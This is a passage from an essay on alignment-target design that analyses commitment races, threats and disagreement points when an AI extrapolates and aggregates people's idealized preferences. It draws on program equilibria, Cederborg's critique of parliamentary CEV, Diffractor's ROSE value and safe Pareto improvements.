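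The protocol is meant to leave only one race, at the very beginning, but its rules can create others. The delay has a fixed length because people would race to end it if they could end it early. People might also hurry to submit their sealed decisions, because an early submission suggests that the person doesn't intend to withdraw. The remedy is to accept no sealed decisions until part of the delay has passed.

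Another rule lets people improve on a hasty outcome. Ben may notice that Ana has claimed some units that he values highly and she barely wants. He can offer her others in exchange and let her decision depend on his offer, even though his delay ends later than hers. She may reject the offer and wait for a better one, so the last offer may come too late for her to consider. The author suggests a deadline for offers and a minimum wait before anyone can reject them. To avoid circular conditions, Ben would also have to give up conditioning his decision on any commitment that takes effect between Ana's and his. The author is not sure this would be enough in more complicated cases.

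The initial race still matters, because Ana gets 40 units more than Ben for being a minute earlier. But an extrapolation procedure doesn't have to reward speed. The AI could collect demands for a while and then draw lots to decide whose delay ends first. The mandatory delay would stop people from binding themselves before the draw, as long as they had no other way to do it.

The author considers this the hardest part of the proposal, since AI agents would have to find commitments on the shared system easier to make or more credible than commitments elsewhere. Idealized people could also make commitments inside their own minds. If Ana rewrites herself at minute 1 so that she will never accept less than 70, the new Ana will gladly confirm her demand an hour later. To keep the commitment revocable, the AI would have to treat the rewrite as a request, leave Ana unchanged during the delay, and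 then ask her whether to proceed.

An updateless Ben might also confirm from second place, as might someone who wants a reputation for ruthlessness. Making everyone anonymous would prevent such reputations, but it would also destroy good ones. The AI can detect both behaviors by recording how often people confirm from second place. It can detect whether a race remains by checking whether people who publish earlier receive more.

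### Accept only commitments that respond to the other person's

Ana can also make her commitment depend on Ben's. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) makes this idea precise by having players submit computer programs that can read one another as text before choosing an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit the same program, which cooperates if the two texts are identical and betrays otherwise, so both cooperate. Neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then betray them, leaving them with at most the payoff for mutual betrayal, which is less than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

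Ana and Ben could each submit a program that yields if the other program is identical and stands firm otherwise. Each would get 50 units, and either would get at most 30 by switching to a different program. But if Ben's program had an extra comma, both programs would stand firm, and Ana and Ben would get nothing.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing texts, and so treat programs that behave alike the same way. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes another approach, where a program cooperates if it can prove that the other will reciprocate, though this remains open to some exploitation. Idealized people would need an approach like these because no two of them are identical.

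Someone also has to check whether the conditions hold. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that AIs that can't read one another could jointly build a much more capable system to verify their commitments. But it calls it doubtful that such a system would be worth building, or that it could always understand minds as complex as theirs. These doubts matter less for an extrapolation procedure, which needs an AI that can model everyone anyway, because extrapolating Ana's volition requires being able to tell what she would do.

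*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that conditional commitments make cooperation possible in a wide range of games. In its model, each player chooses a commitment device, a rule that selects the player's action according to which device the other player has chosen. The device must not respond directly to the other player's action, because that can lead to contradictions. For example, if two shops promise to undercut each other's price by $50, no pair of prices keeps both promises. A player may also decline to commit and choose an action in the original game, and the other player's device cannot react to that action.

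Their theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many strategies. In such a game, each player can get some amount that the other can't prevent. With a single set of devices, the players can reach any outcome, including a lottery between outcomes, that gives each player at least that amount on average, and neither could gain by changing only their own device. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to more players, provided that those who punish someone for deviating can coordinate.

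Ana and Ben can each guarantee themselves 30 units by yielding. The theorem therefore allows an even split, a 70–30 split in either person's favor, and every division in between. It also allows some very wasteful results. If both devices follow a shared lottery in which both people yield 60% of the time and both stand firm 40% of the time, each person averages only 30. If Ben leaves this arrangement, Ana's device stands firm, so he can't get more than 30 by leaving. Conditional commitments can therefore support a good agreement, but they don't ensure that people choose one.

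People can still make unconditional demands. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), any pair of definite actions that is an equilibrium in the original game remains one when players submit programs, because each can submit a program that always takes the same action. Ana can submit "always stand firm", and Ben's best reply is still to yield. A designer who wants only conditional commitments would have to reject such programs. Ana might then submit a program that yields only in a situation that will never arise, so the AI would have to check what her program does in realistic cases.

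Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people need a lot of coordination to choose among so many equilibria. They compare the problem to a buyer and seller in an office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Talking beforehand makes a sale much more likely. They also suggest offering a smaller set of commitment devices that leads only to efficient or fair outcomes. An AI running an extrapolation could limit the devices in this way, but whoever chose them would also be deciding much of the verdict.

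The AI could offer a fair lottery instead of a fixed division. Kalai and colleagues describe one for two people who want the same indivisible item. Each secretly writes down 1 or 2. If the numbers match, one person gets the item, and if they differ, the other does. Either person can make the odds even by choosing at random, whatever the other does. If Ana and Ben used this method to decide who gets 70 units and who gets 30, each would average 50 without trusting the AI's coin. But Ben must be unable to predict Ana's number, just as he would have to be unable to predict the coin.

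People may also have private information they hesitate to reveal. If Ben admits that he desperately needs 30 units, Ana may conclude that he will accept 30. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* examines commitments in which players reveal information only under certain conditions. It gives examples where this makes an efficient outcome possible when the ability to reveal information is not enough. Ben might disclose his need only if Ana's commitment prevents her from using it against him. Since the AI already knows what he needs, it could also take this into account without telling Ana.

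*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* tests a simpler form of conditional commitment with AI agents that learn by trial and error. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and accepts or declines the joint plan. The plan binds them only if everyone accepts. Otherwise, each agent chooses freely. In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, while agents without the mechanism learned to betray. In a game where players share the benefits of what each contributes, groups of two, three, five and ten agents accepted the joint plan more than 99% of the time.

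Another of the games has no single-round deal that helps both players. When one gains 2, the other loses 1, and without a deal both get 0. When agents could commit to several rounds at a time, they learned to take turns, and each gained 1 over two rounds. Idealized people might also take turns across several disputes, with Ana yielding about galaxies and Ben about something else.

Mutual betrayal remains an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, even with the mechanism. To help agents find better agreements, the researchers penalized proposals that would leave anyone worse off than having no deal, during some of the training. None of the games was chicken, where the right to decline is a bigger problem. Suppose a proposed deal gives Ana and Ben 50 each, and they return to the original game if either declines. Ana does better to decline if she thinks the chance that Ben would then stand firm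 is below 2/7 (about 29%). If Ben is equally confident that she would yield, both decline, both stand firm, and they get nothing. An AI that sees people rejecting even splits should therefore look at what they expect to happen without a deal.

### Settle constraints before demands

Ana may be able to avoid a foolish early demand by committing to something less specific. Kalai and colleagues thought that a complete model of commitment should let people bind themselves gradually, with others seeing only part of what they had done. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* has this structure. Two agents each work towards choosing a program that determines what they demand and what they do if bargaining fails. The model divides their interaction at time *T*, when both first know which single program each has committed to.

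Before *T*, an agent can restrict which programs it may later choose, for example by adopting a norm of impartiality. It can open or close a channel for learning about the other agent's commitments. It can also spend time thinking or developing new ways to commit. After *T*, the programs bargain. They either reach compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones and carry out their plans for disagreement.

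An early restriction can protect an agent while it is still learning. For example, Ana could commit to treating both sides impartially before she knows what impartiality requires. If she worries that Ben will make a large demand in the meantime, she can close her channel to show him that the demand won't influence her. But if he closes his too, they may clash.

In the model, the agents determine when *T* arrives, so either can postpone it by refusing to look. An extrapolation procedure could fix *T* in advance and open all the channels together. Nobody could then gain by choosing a better moment to look or bind themselves, but people's programs might still be incompatible. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium or even have accurate beliefs about each other.

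The designer could also limit the early commitments so that they can't clash. This extends the model, which does not represent choices by the agents' developers. Suppose each person may register a floor, the least they will accept. If the AI accepts any floors that add up to no more than 100, Ana can register 70 first and leave Ben with at most 30, so they will race to register. If no floor may exceed 50, the total can't exceed 100 and registering early gains nothing. With a hundred people and a hundred units, the limit would be one unit each.

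But the limit has to be set in some unit, and the choice of unit can favor one party's standard of fairness. In the galaxy example, a limit of 50 galaxies lets Ben secure what he thinks is fair but prevents Ana from securing the 67 she thinks is fair. A limit of 66.7 points of satisfaction favors her standard instead. Either limit prevents clashes only between floors, so the procedure still needs a way to divide whatever remains above them.

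Another weakness of early commitments is that a person may make them before she has thought of some important possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, discusses what an updateless agent should do when it later thinks of such a possibility. A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan, while an open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given the new possibility at the start and then follows the plan that would have been best given that probability.

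In their example, Alice plays chicken against a predictor who foresees what she will do. A normal predictor swerves if Alice is certain to stand firm, but a "crazy" one never swerves. Alice loses 1 if she swerves and 10 if they crash. At first she hasn't thought of crazy predictors, so she plans always to stand firm. When her opponent refuses to swerve, the possibility of a crazy predictor occurs to her. She swerves if she decides that she should have given that possibility a probability above 10%.

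The threshold is higher for Ana and Ben because a clash is less bad compared with yielding. If Ben is immovable with probability *p* and would otherwise give way to a firm Ana, standing firm earns her 70(1 − *p*) on average, and planning to yield earns her 30. She should plan to yield if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Suppose she hasn't considered that people might be immovable until Ben insists on 70. If she decides she should have set *p* at 60% from the start, she yields and gets 30. If she decides she should have set it at 20%, she stands firm and both get nothing, even though she can now see that he is immovable. An open-minded agent reconsiders what it should have believed at the start, but it doesn't treat Ben's demand as evidence about which kind of person he is.

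This kind of open-mindedness suits idealization, which is supposed to make people aware of things they had never considered. The AI could allow an early commitment if the person agrees to review it whenever they become aware of something new. However, a Ben who would have given way could pretend to be immovable so that Ana thinks of that possibility and yields. Macé and colleagues accept that others can sometimes exploit an open-minded agent like this. They show that no policy can always avoid such exploitation and also always be the best one from the agent's original position, and they prefer the policy that is best from that position.

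A commenter under *Open-minded updatelessness* objects that an agent gives up value by being able to revoke its commitments. The reply is that the agent loses nothing in expectation when the loss is measured by its improved judgment of what it should have believed at the start. This is a good answer if Ana would have wanted to know about the new possibility. But it doesn't end the race, because Ben can still gain by choosing when and how she first thinks of that possibility. The AI could reduce his advantage by telling everyone early that immovable people exist and roughly how common they are.

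Open-minded people might also want to become closed-minded. According to Macé and colleagues, one reason could be that a fixed policy is easier for others to simulate, and so a more effective commitment. Ana would then have the usual incentive to stop thinking before Ben does. The designer can test for this by comparing people who are allowed to give up their open-mindedness with copies who are not. If many of those who are allowed to give it up do so shortly before they bargain, they are probably doing it to commit themselves.

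### Resolutions people bring with them

These rules apply inside the procedure, but people can commit themselves before it begins. Ana might resolve today never to yield to anyone, because she is proud or because she expects an AI to idealize her. If idealization preserves the resolution and Ben gives way, she gets 70 units instead of 50. Ben has the same incentive, so the race starts now, among people who know less and have thought less than their idealized versions.

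This is a strong reason for the AI to dissolve such resolutions. Once Ana understands more, she may not want to keep a resolution made out of pride or to gain an advantage over Ben. But some resolutions are central to a person's values. Ana might have promised her dying father that she would protect a forest, or decided never to give in to blackmail. If the AI removed every resolution that made her less willing to concede, it might leave her with values she doesn't recognize. If it also failed to find Ben's resolutions, he could easily exploit her.

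The AI could ask whether Ana would keep her resolution if nobody could find out about it. She would probably still protect the forest, but she would have no reason to insist on 70 units, because doing so couldn't influence Ben. However, this test might also rule out her refusal to pay blackmailers, which is useful mainly because blackmailers expect it.

It may be better to ask what would happen if everyone made the same resolution. Ana and Ben get nothing if they both insist on 70, but if they both refuse to pay blackmailers, blackmail is unprofitable and nobody loses. This test identifies many attempts to gain at other people's expense, but it doesn't resolve honest disagreements about fairness, like the one over the galaxies, because either standard would avoid conflict if everyone insisted on it.

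Dissolving strategic resolutions may not discourage people from making them. Suppose the AI detects Ana's resolution with probability *s*, and Ben gives way if the AI misses it. Ana gets 70 units if the resolution goes undetected and 50 if the AI dissolves it, so she loses nothing by trying. If the AI instead gives her only 30 when it detects the resolution, she gains on average only if *s* is below one half. But then the AI may mistake someone's sincere vow for a bargaining tactic, and that person would lose 20 units.

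The designer could also extrapolate people as they were on some date before they had heard of the procedure. This would exclude any preparations they made after that date, but also any real moral growth. It would have no effect on someone who had always been stubborn. Whichever rule the designer chooses, the AI can run Ana's idealization with and without the resolution. If the resolution changes only the minimum share she will accept, and not her wishes about the world, it was probably a bargaining tactic.

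An actual person can also prepare by changing the world instead of her own mind. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions Cold War control systems that the Soviet Union presumably built to launch nuclear weapons on sensor input alone. Ana could build a machine that destroys the 100 units unless the procedure awards her 70. Idealizing her wouldn't dismantle the machine, even if her idealized version regretted building it. The AI would have to disarm it or decide whether to let the present Ana's threat influence a verdict that is supposed to come from her wiser self.

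## Choose what happens if there is no agreement

Ana can bind herself to demanding 70 units, but Ben has a reason to give way only if refusing would leave him with less than 30. The value of a hard commitment therefore depends on the disagreement point, which is what each of them would get without an agreement. If Ben would get *b* units, Ana can't expect him to accept less than that, however firmly she binds herself. If she would get *a* units, she can gain at most 100 − *a* − *b* by committing. When *a* and *b* add up to 100, neither of them can gain by committing first.

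But improving the disagreement point a little can make matters worse. Suppose each person gets *d* units after a clash, and the other payoffs in the game of chicken stay the same. If *d* is below 30, each stands firm with probability 20/(50 − *d*) in the symmetric equilibrium. If *d* is 30 or more, both always stand firm.

| Each gets after a clash | Each stands firm | Chance of a clash | Each expects |
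|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 40 |
| 20 | 67% | 44% | 37 |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 30 |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 50 |

A small consolation makes standing firm less risky, so people do it more often, and they lose more from the extra clashes than they gain from the consolation. They do better than in the original game only if *d* is above 42. At 50, they always clash but lose nothing by it. The table assumes that the only possible demand is 70, but it shows why a designer should be wary of offering too small a consolation.

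### Doing nothing, shutting down or sharing equally

Arbital would have the AI leave alone whatever people can't agree on, such as pizza toppings. This works less well for galaxies. If the AI leaves all 100 galaxies alone, Ana, who wants them untouched, gets exactly what she wants and has no reason to offer Ben anything. If people can settle galaxies without the AI's help, whoever owns the most rockets has the advantage.

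Shutting down the AI if there is no agreement favors whoever would do best without it. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 units of value to divide if they agree. Ben is comfortable and values life after a shutdown at 40 units, while Ana has a fatal disease that only the AI could cure, so she values life after a shutdown at 0. If each gets at least that much and they split the remaining 60 units evenly, Ben gets 70 and Ana gets 30, even though Ben hasn't had to commit to anything.

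People might also expect to try again after a shutdown, and would then have less to lose by refusing. Arbital warns against many attempts for another reason. If a project went through a dozen definitions of CEV before one passed inspection, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

Another option is to give each person control of an equal share. Ana and Ben would each have 50 units without any agreement. They could still trade, but neither would have any reason to give in to a demand for 70. This removes the prize from the original race, though it has problems of its own:

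- It can settle an argument about fairness in advance. In the galaxy example, 50 galaxies each is Ben's standard, and Ana's argument for equal satisfaction never gets a hearing.
- Some questions have no shares, such as whether anyone may settle other galaxies at all.
- People care about what others do with their shares. Someone could use theirs to create people and hurt them.
- The designer has to decide who gets a share. Arbital would count everyone now alive, because that is a simple line that includes everyone in the current political process. A commenter on the page finds it no more obvious than counting everyone who has ever lived, or weighting people by their present influence.

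The same commenter imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to treat people decently. He thinks people could justifiably object whether he divided everything equally or did nothing.

### Bargaining as if chance decided

A designer could also let a randomly chosen person decide everything if talks fail. Ana and Ben would each have an even chance of taking all 100 units, so each would get 50 on average. This rule looks as fair as equal shares, and the parliamentary version of CEV uses a form of it.

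Bostrom designed his parliament for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In his proposal, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. They act as though an option with 30% of the votes had a 30% chance of happening, but the option with the most votes always wins.

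The pretense is meant to protect minorities. A bloc with 51% of the votes would have no reason to compromise if it knew it would win, but if it believes that the other 49% have a 49% chance of getting their way, it will make concessions on whatever they care about most. One contributor to the discussion concluded that the natural disagreement point is a lottery over the top-ranked option under each theory, weighted by the theory's probability.

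In parliamentary CEV, the delegates represent people. Arbital gives the example of vegans, who shouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be safe to give an AI, noticed that the same mechanism helps people who want to do harm. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes a tiny number of fanatics who believe everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless they get a better offer. The heretics' delegates have to act as though those few votes might decide the matter, so they offer to vote for a lesser punishment. The fanatics' delegates accept because they prefer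 a large chance of the lesser punishment to a small chance of the worst one. Nearly everyone then votes for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out. This punishment can still be atrocious, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose a good future is worth +1 to each ordinary person, getting nothing is worth 0, and the future that 1% of the population would create is worth −100 to everyone else. If the other 99% all want the good future, the chance baseline is worth

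0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

to each of them. That is less than 0, so they would accept getting nothing, and the 1% could demand the use of all the resources in exchange for not hurting anyone.

The worse the harm, the more the 1% can demand. If the rest value the 1%'s preferred outcome at −1,000, the baseline falls to −9.01, and they would accept a guaranteed outcome nine times as bad as the good future is good. In general, a fraction *e* of the population can push the baseline below zero if the others value its preferred outcome at less than −(1 − *e*)/*e*. For one person in a million, that threshold is about minus one million. The baseline is the worst deal that the rest would accept. A rule that shared out the gains from agreement would leave them somewhat better off, but worse threats would still lower the whole range.

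The argument also works without torture. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested a smaller version with five people, a cake and a sadist who likes spanking. If a share of the cake is worth +1 to each of the other four and a hard spanking is worth −10, a one-in-five chance that the sadist wins makes their baseline 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. They would rather accept a mild spanking worth −1, and no cake, than take that chance. In a real vote they would beat the sadist by four to one, so he has power over them only because the negotiation starts from a baseline in which he might win.

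The pretense is also awkward for CEV, because fully informed delegates would know that the AI will not draw lots. The designer has to make them ignore this, much as Arbital's staged check requires removing people's worry about being checked.

Yudkowsky said the problem was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the baseline. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. His concession leaves open what should replace that baseline.

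Cederborg argues in a later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), that two simple repairs fail. The first is to drop the pretense, but then a united 51% can do anything it likes to the other 49%, even if it only mildly prefers to hurt them. The second is to let delegates vote only for options that leave nobody worse off. Cederborg objects that, with billions of people, everything an AI might do, including nothing, makes somebody worse off, so there would be nothing to vote on. Whether that is true depends on what the options are compared with. If they are compared with doing nothing, then doing nothing is allowed, but a single fanatic who hates to see heretics prosper could veto everything else.

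### People who want harm and people who threaten it

Cederborg's fanatics sincerely want to punish the heretics and would do so even if nobody ever gave in to them, whereas a strategic party threatens harm only because it expects a concession. A known refusal to give in to blackmail may therefore deter the strategic party, but not the fanatics. Bostrom wanted to stipulate that delegates don't blackmail one another, though he hadn't fully specified this rule. It might not cover the fanatics either, because they are only voting for what they want.

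The difference between a threat and a wish may disappear if people can rewrite their own values, though Cederborg's argument doesn't include this inference. Ana can turn her threat to ruin Ben into a wish by changing her values so that she would enjoy ruining him. An AI that examined only her present mind would then find a sincere preference. It would have to look at her history to learn that she acquired this preference in order to influence Ben.

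She could gain a lot by doing this. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets all 100 units if talks fail, and she and Ben split the gains from agreement evenly. Each expects 50 units from the toss, so they agree on 50 each. Then Ana gives herself a taste for cruelty, so that if she wins the toss, she will also hurt Ben in a way he would give up 100 units to avoid. His expectation from the toss falls to (100 − 100)/2 = 0, while hers is still 50, leaving aside any pleasure she takes in the cruelty. They split the other 50 units, so she gets 75 and he gets 25. If he would give up 200 units to avoid the harm, she would get all 100.

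Ben can respond by acquiring the same taste. If the harm is 100, they return to 50 units each, but each now expects 0 instead of 50 if talks fail. This is an arms race rather than a commitment race, because Ben still gains 25 units by copying Ana after he learns what she did. It becomes a commitment race if Ana also binds herself to taking 75 units no matter how Ben changes.

A decent person might refuse to become cruel for the sake of 25 units, especially since she would actually act cruelly if talks failed and she won the toss. That offers some protection, but it gives the advantage to the people who mind least about becoming cruel. A commenter under *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* makes the related point that if the fallback depends on what each agent would sincerely do, agents have an extra incentive to change their preferences before they bargain. The commenter doesn't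 consider this a strong objection, since the scheme probably doesn't reward honesty about preferences anyway.

Adding up people's rescaled wishes gave Ana and Ben a reason to tamper with themselves, and it can also reward a much more extreme change. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an AI rescales everyone's utility function to have the same variance and then maximizes the sum. Bob gives the highest score to exactly one outcome and the lowest to all the others. If there are *N* outcomes, rescaling makes the gap between his favorite and the rest about √*N*. For someone whose scores are spread evenly, the gap between best and worst is only about 3.5. With 10²¹ outcomes, Bob outweighs eight billion such people, whatever his favorite outcome is. Anyone who could become as single-minded as Bob about an outcome they already liked would have a reason to do it.

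The with-and-without test for resolutions people bring with them could also detect cruelty that Ana adopted as a tactic, but someone who had always been cruel would pass it.

### Ignoring hostile preferences

Cederborg's remedy is to filter preferences by what they are about, regardless of where they came from. In his example, the AI would take account of a preference about an ordinary man named Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule protects everyone else. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics meets neither condition, so their delegates can't vote for the worst punishment, and the heretics have no reason to agree to a lesser one. Ana's manufactured cruelty towards Ben would fail the test just as a lifelong hatred would, so she would gain nothing by acquiring it.

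The AI would then sometimes refuse what nearly everyone wants. Cederborg illustrates this with Dave, who cracks his knuckles. Everybody else wants the AI to change him so that he no longer enjoys it, they agree on everything else, and nobody cares about autonomy for its own sake. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that follows the rule will leave him alone. Cederborg takes this as a reason not to build an AI that does what a group wants. He thinks giving people influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts is necessary for safety, but not sufficient. A supporter of CEV could reply that the rule overrides humanity's joint verdict before anyone has worked out what that verdict is.

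The rule's wording also leaves gaps. Some fanatics may believe that punishment saves the soul, so their wish to punish heretics does express concern for the heretics' well-being as the fanatics understand it. The AI would need its own account of well-being to exclude such wishes. In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates and tortures vast numbers of new minds that each heretic cares about. It is unclear whether a wish for this is a preference about the heretics or about the new minds, who have no delegates. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the rule would solve the problem, and a designer could explicitly extend the rule to the new minds.

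A person can also use the right to disapprove to bargain. If Ana's greatest wish is for Ben to forgive her, the AI ignores that wish unless he approves, because it is a preference about him and mostly for her own benefit. Ben could bind himself to withhold approval until she gives him 20 units. The rule would still have prevented something much worse, but it would also have let Ben make a new commitment.

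It also leaves the original dispute unresolved. Neither Ana's demand for 70 units nor her wish for untouched galaxies is a preference about Ben, so she and Ben could still race to make commitments about both, although wanting to hurt each other could no longer raise the stakes.

### Rules that pay less for threats

If people can choose what they will do after a failed negotiation, the disagreement point becomes part of the game. In John Nash's variable-threat model, each player first makes a binding announcement of what they will do if there is no agreement. These threats determine the disagreement point, and the Nash solution divides the gains relative to it. A player may therefore choose a threat that would hurt both players but hurt the other one more.

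When the players can also pay each other in something they value equally, the result is the CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive". Each player gets half of the largest total they can produce together, plus half of what that player would win in a contest where each tries to maximize their own payoff minus the other's. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that this gives everyone an incentive to invent new ways of hurting people. A player who acquires an option that costs nothing to use, and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it.

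A small game shows how much the choice of rule matters. Ben controls a spaceport and has three options. Ana can only pay him or accept payment from him, in units.

| Ben's choice | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A joint plan | 60 | 40 |
| His own plan | 10 | 50 |
| Sabotage | −60 | 40 |

The joint plan produces the most, 100 units, so Ana and Ben should choose it and then decide how to divide the units. Under CoCo, Ben gets half of the 100 units plus half of the largest lead he can take over Ana. Sabotage gives him a lead of 100, so he gets 50 + 50 = 100 and Ana gets nothing. Without the option to sabotage, his best lead would be the 40 units from his own plan, and he would get 70.

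Diffractor's first alternative is to take threats seriously only if the players would want to carry them out, so the fallback has to be an equilibrium. Sabotage would leave Ben 10 units worse off than his own plan, so he wouldn't do it. The fallback is therefore 10 units for Ana and 50 for Ben. They split the other 40 evenly, and Ben gets 70 whether or not he can sabotage anything.

In many games this doesn't produce a single fallback. Chicken has one equilibrium that favors Ana and another that favors Ben, so they would disagree about the fallback just as they did about the units. A commenter also doubts that one can so easily dismiss threats that would hurt whoever carries them out. An updateless player may have chosen to go straight because that was the best policy overall, and will follow through.

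Diffractor later proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. With two players, it averages the results of giving each player the initiative. The player with the initiative chooses a move, expecting the other to respond purely out of self-interest, and gives the other just enough to cooperate. The other player then offers to switch to the best joint plan and keeps whatever that adds. In the spaceport game, both orders give the same result because Ana has only one move. Ben could get 50 on his own, so Ana makes sure he gets 50 from the joint plan and keeps the other 50.

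The rules differ even more if Ben changes himself so that sabotage is worth 51 to him, one unit more than his own plan.

| | CoCo: Ana, Ben | Equilibrium fallback: Ana, Ben | ROSE: Ana, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben can't sabotage | 30, 70 | 30, 70 | 50, 50 |
| He can, but it is worth only 40 to him | 0, 100 | 30, 70 | 50, 50 |
| It is worth 51 to him | −5.5, 105.5 | −5.5, 105.5 | 49, 51 |

The equilibrium fallback protects Ana if Ben only threatens sabotage, but not if he has learned to enjoy it slightly. He would then actually carry it out, so the fallback becomes −60 for her and 51 for him. Ana gives up a lot to avoid that outcome, and the tiny change in Ben's tastes shifts 35.5 units from her to him. Under ROSE the same change shifts one unit, because Ana compensates Ben for what sabotage is worth to him, not for the harm it would do to her.

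ROSE still gives people a reason to change what they value. If Ben made himself value sabotage at 90, he would get 90. But he would also get 90 if he made himself want a harmless monument just as much, so cruelty has no special advantage. This is better than a baseline under which people with the cruelest preferences gain the most.

ROSE resists threats that rely only on the power to destroy a certain amount of someone's payoff, but Diffractor doesn't claim it is immune to threats. A player can still gain from a move that ruins every response except the one they want. The gain depends on what the threatener gets out of it, so it doesn't grow without limit as the harm gets worse. With more players, ROSE still gives each of them at least what they could guarantee alone. Diffractor left open whether anyone can compute it efficiently for large groups, which matters if the group is humanity. If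 players can't pay each other, a game can have several ROSE outcomes, so people could disagree about which to choose.

### A baseline without coercion

David Gauthier, a philosopher who tried to derive morality from bargaining between self-interested people, put a moral limit on the disagreement point. Under his Lockean proviso, the fallback may not include making others worse off, except as far as necessary to avoid becoming worse off oneself. "Worse off" here means worse off than a person would be if the others weren't there. If Ana would have 10 units without Ben, and Ben would have 50 without Ana, the fallback can't include Ben sabotaging Ana, even if he enjoys it. Starting from 10 and 50 and splitting the gains from agreement evenly gives Ana 30 and Ben 70.

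Gauthier gives two reasons for excluding threats. The first is that rational people wouldn't carry them out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds this strange, because elsewhere Gauthier lets people bind themselves to actions they would later rather avoid. Carlsmith prefers the second reason, that both parties might agree beforehand to a world without threats, since each would otherwise risk suffering them or having to carry them out.

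Carlsmith doubts that this leads to the proviso in particular. He imagines two men, Big and Little, on an island. Big takes all the fruit and beats Little to make him grow a garden, then offers to stop the beatings if Little keeps working voluntarily. Gauthier thinks Little should refuse and hold out for terms that don't start from the beatings. But if Little can bind himself to refuse Big's terms, Big can bind himself to refuse Little's, even when both sets of terms would improve on the present. They would then be in a commitment race over the baseline.

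An extrapolation procedure can avoid that race because its designer can impose the baseline before anyone bargains. Carlsmith's other main worry is harder to avoid. The proviso depends on what each person would have had without the others, which can give strange results. If the island would have grown twice as much fruit for Big alone, Big might be able to claim that his coercion only makes up for the loss. Real people would mostly have died in infancy without anyone else, which makes the comparison even stranger. A fanatic who is miserable because happy heretics exist might also exploit the proviso. He is worse off than he would be without them, so the exception for avoiding one's own loss seems to permit him to hurt them. Cederborg's rule would disregard that kind of grievance, so a designer who used Gauthier's baseline would probably need a similar rule.

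Whatever baseline the designer chooses, the AI can test whether it rewards cruelty. It runs the negotiation once with Ana as she is, and again after giving her a sincere wish to hurt Ben and leaving her other wishes unchanged. If she gets more units in the second run, people who can rewrite their values have a reason to acquire such wishes. The AI should repeat the test with a harmless wish of the same strength. If only the cruel wish raises her share, she is getting more under that baseline because of the harm she could do to Ben.

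## Limit the loss once incompatible demands are fixed

Some demands may still clash, so a designer will want to reduce the loss when they do. But giving people a small payoff after a clash can backfire by making them stand firm more often. For example, if Ana and Ben each get 25 units after a clash, each person's expected payoff would rise from 42 units to 46 if neither changed their behavior. Once they stand firm more often, it falls to 34.

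The 25 units help only if people make the same demands they would have made without the units. Most proposals for limiting the damage are meant to keep those demands unchanged.

### Change what a clash does, but not the bargaining

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever they would have done in the original game. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a representative, backed by an army, who either demands the desert or refrains. If both demand it, they go to war and each country gets −3. If only one does, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both refrain, each gets 1.

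The countries don't know what their representatives will do, but they can give the representatives new instructions. Each representative must leave the army at home and, if both demand the desert, treat that result as though it were still as bad as war. The instructions apply only if both countries give them, because otherwise an armed country could overrun an unarmed one. The representatives have the same choices as before and rank the results the same way, so they should behave as before. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

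The new instructions leave neither country worse off even if there would never have been a war, so nobody has to estimate how likely the war was. In the symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The argument requires only that representatives ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and play two games alike if the games differ only in their labels and scale.

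For this to work on Ana and Ben, they would have to bargain as though they would still lose everything in a clash, even though the AI would give each of them 25 units. An idealized person who knows what the AI knows would know about the 25 units. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) write in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that it seems impossible to verify that someone is acting on altered payoffs if the decision is made in the mind of a person with a stake in the result.

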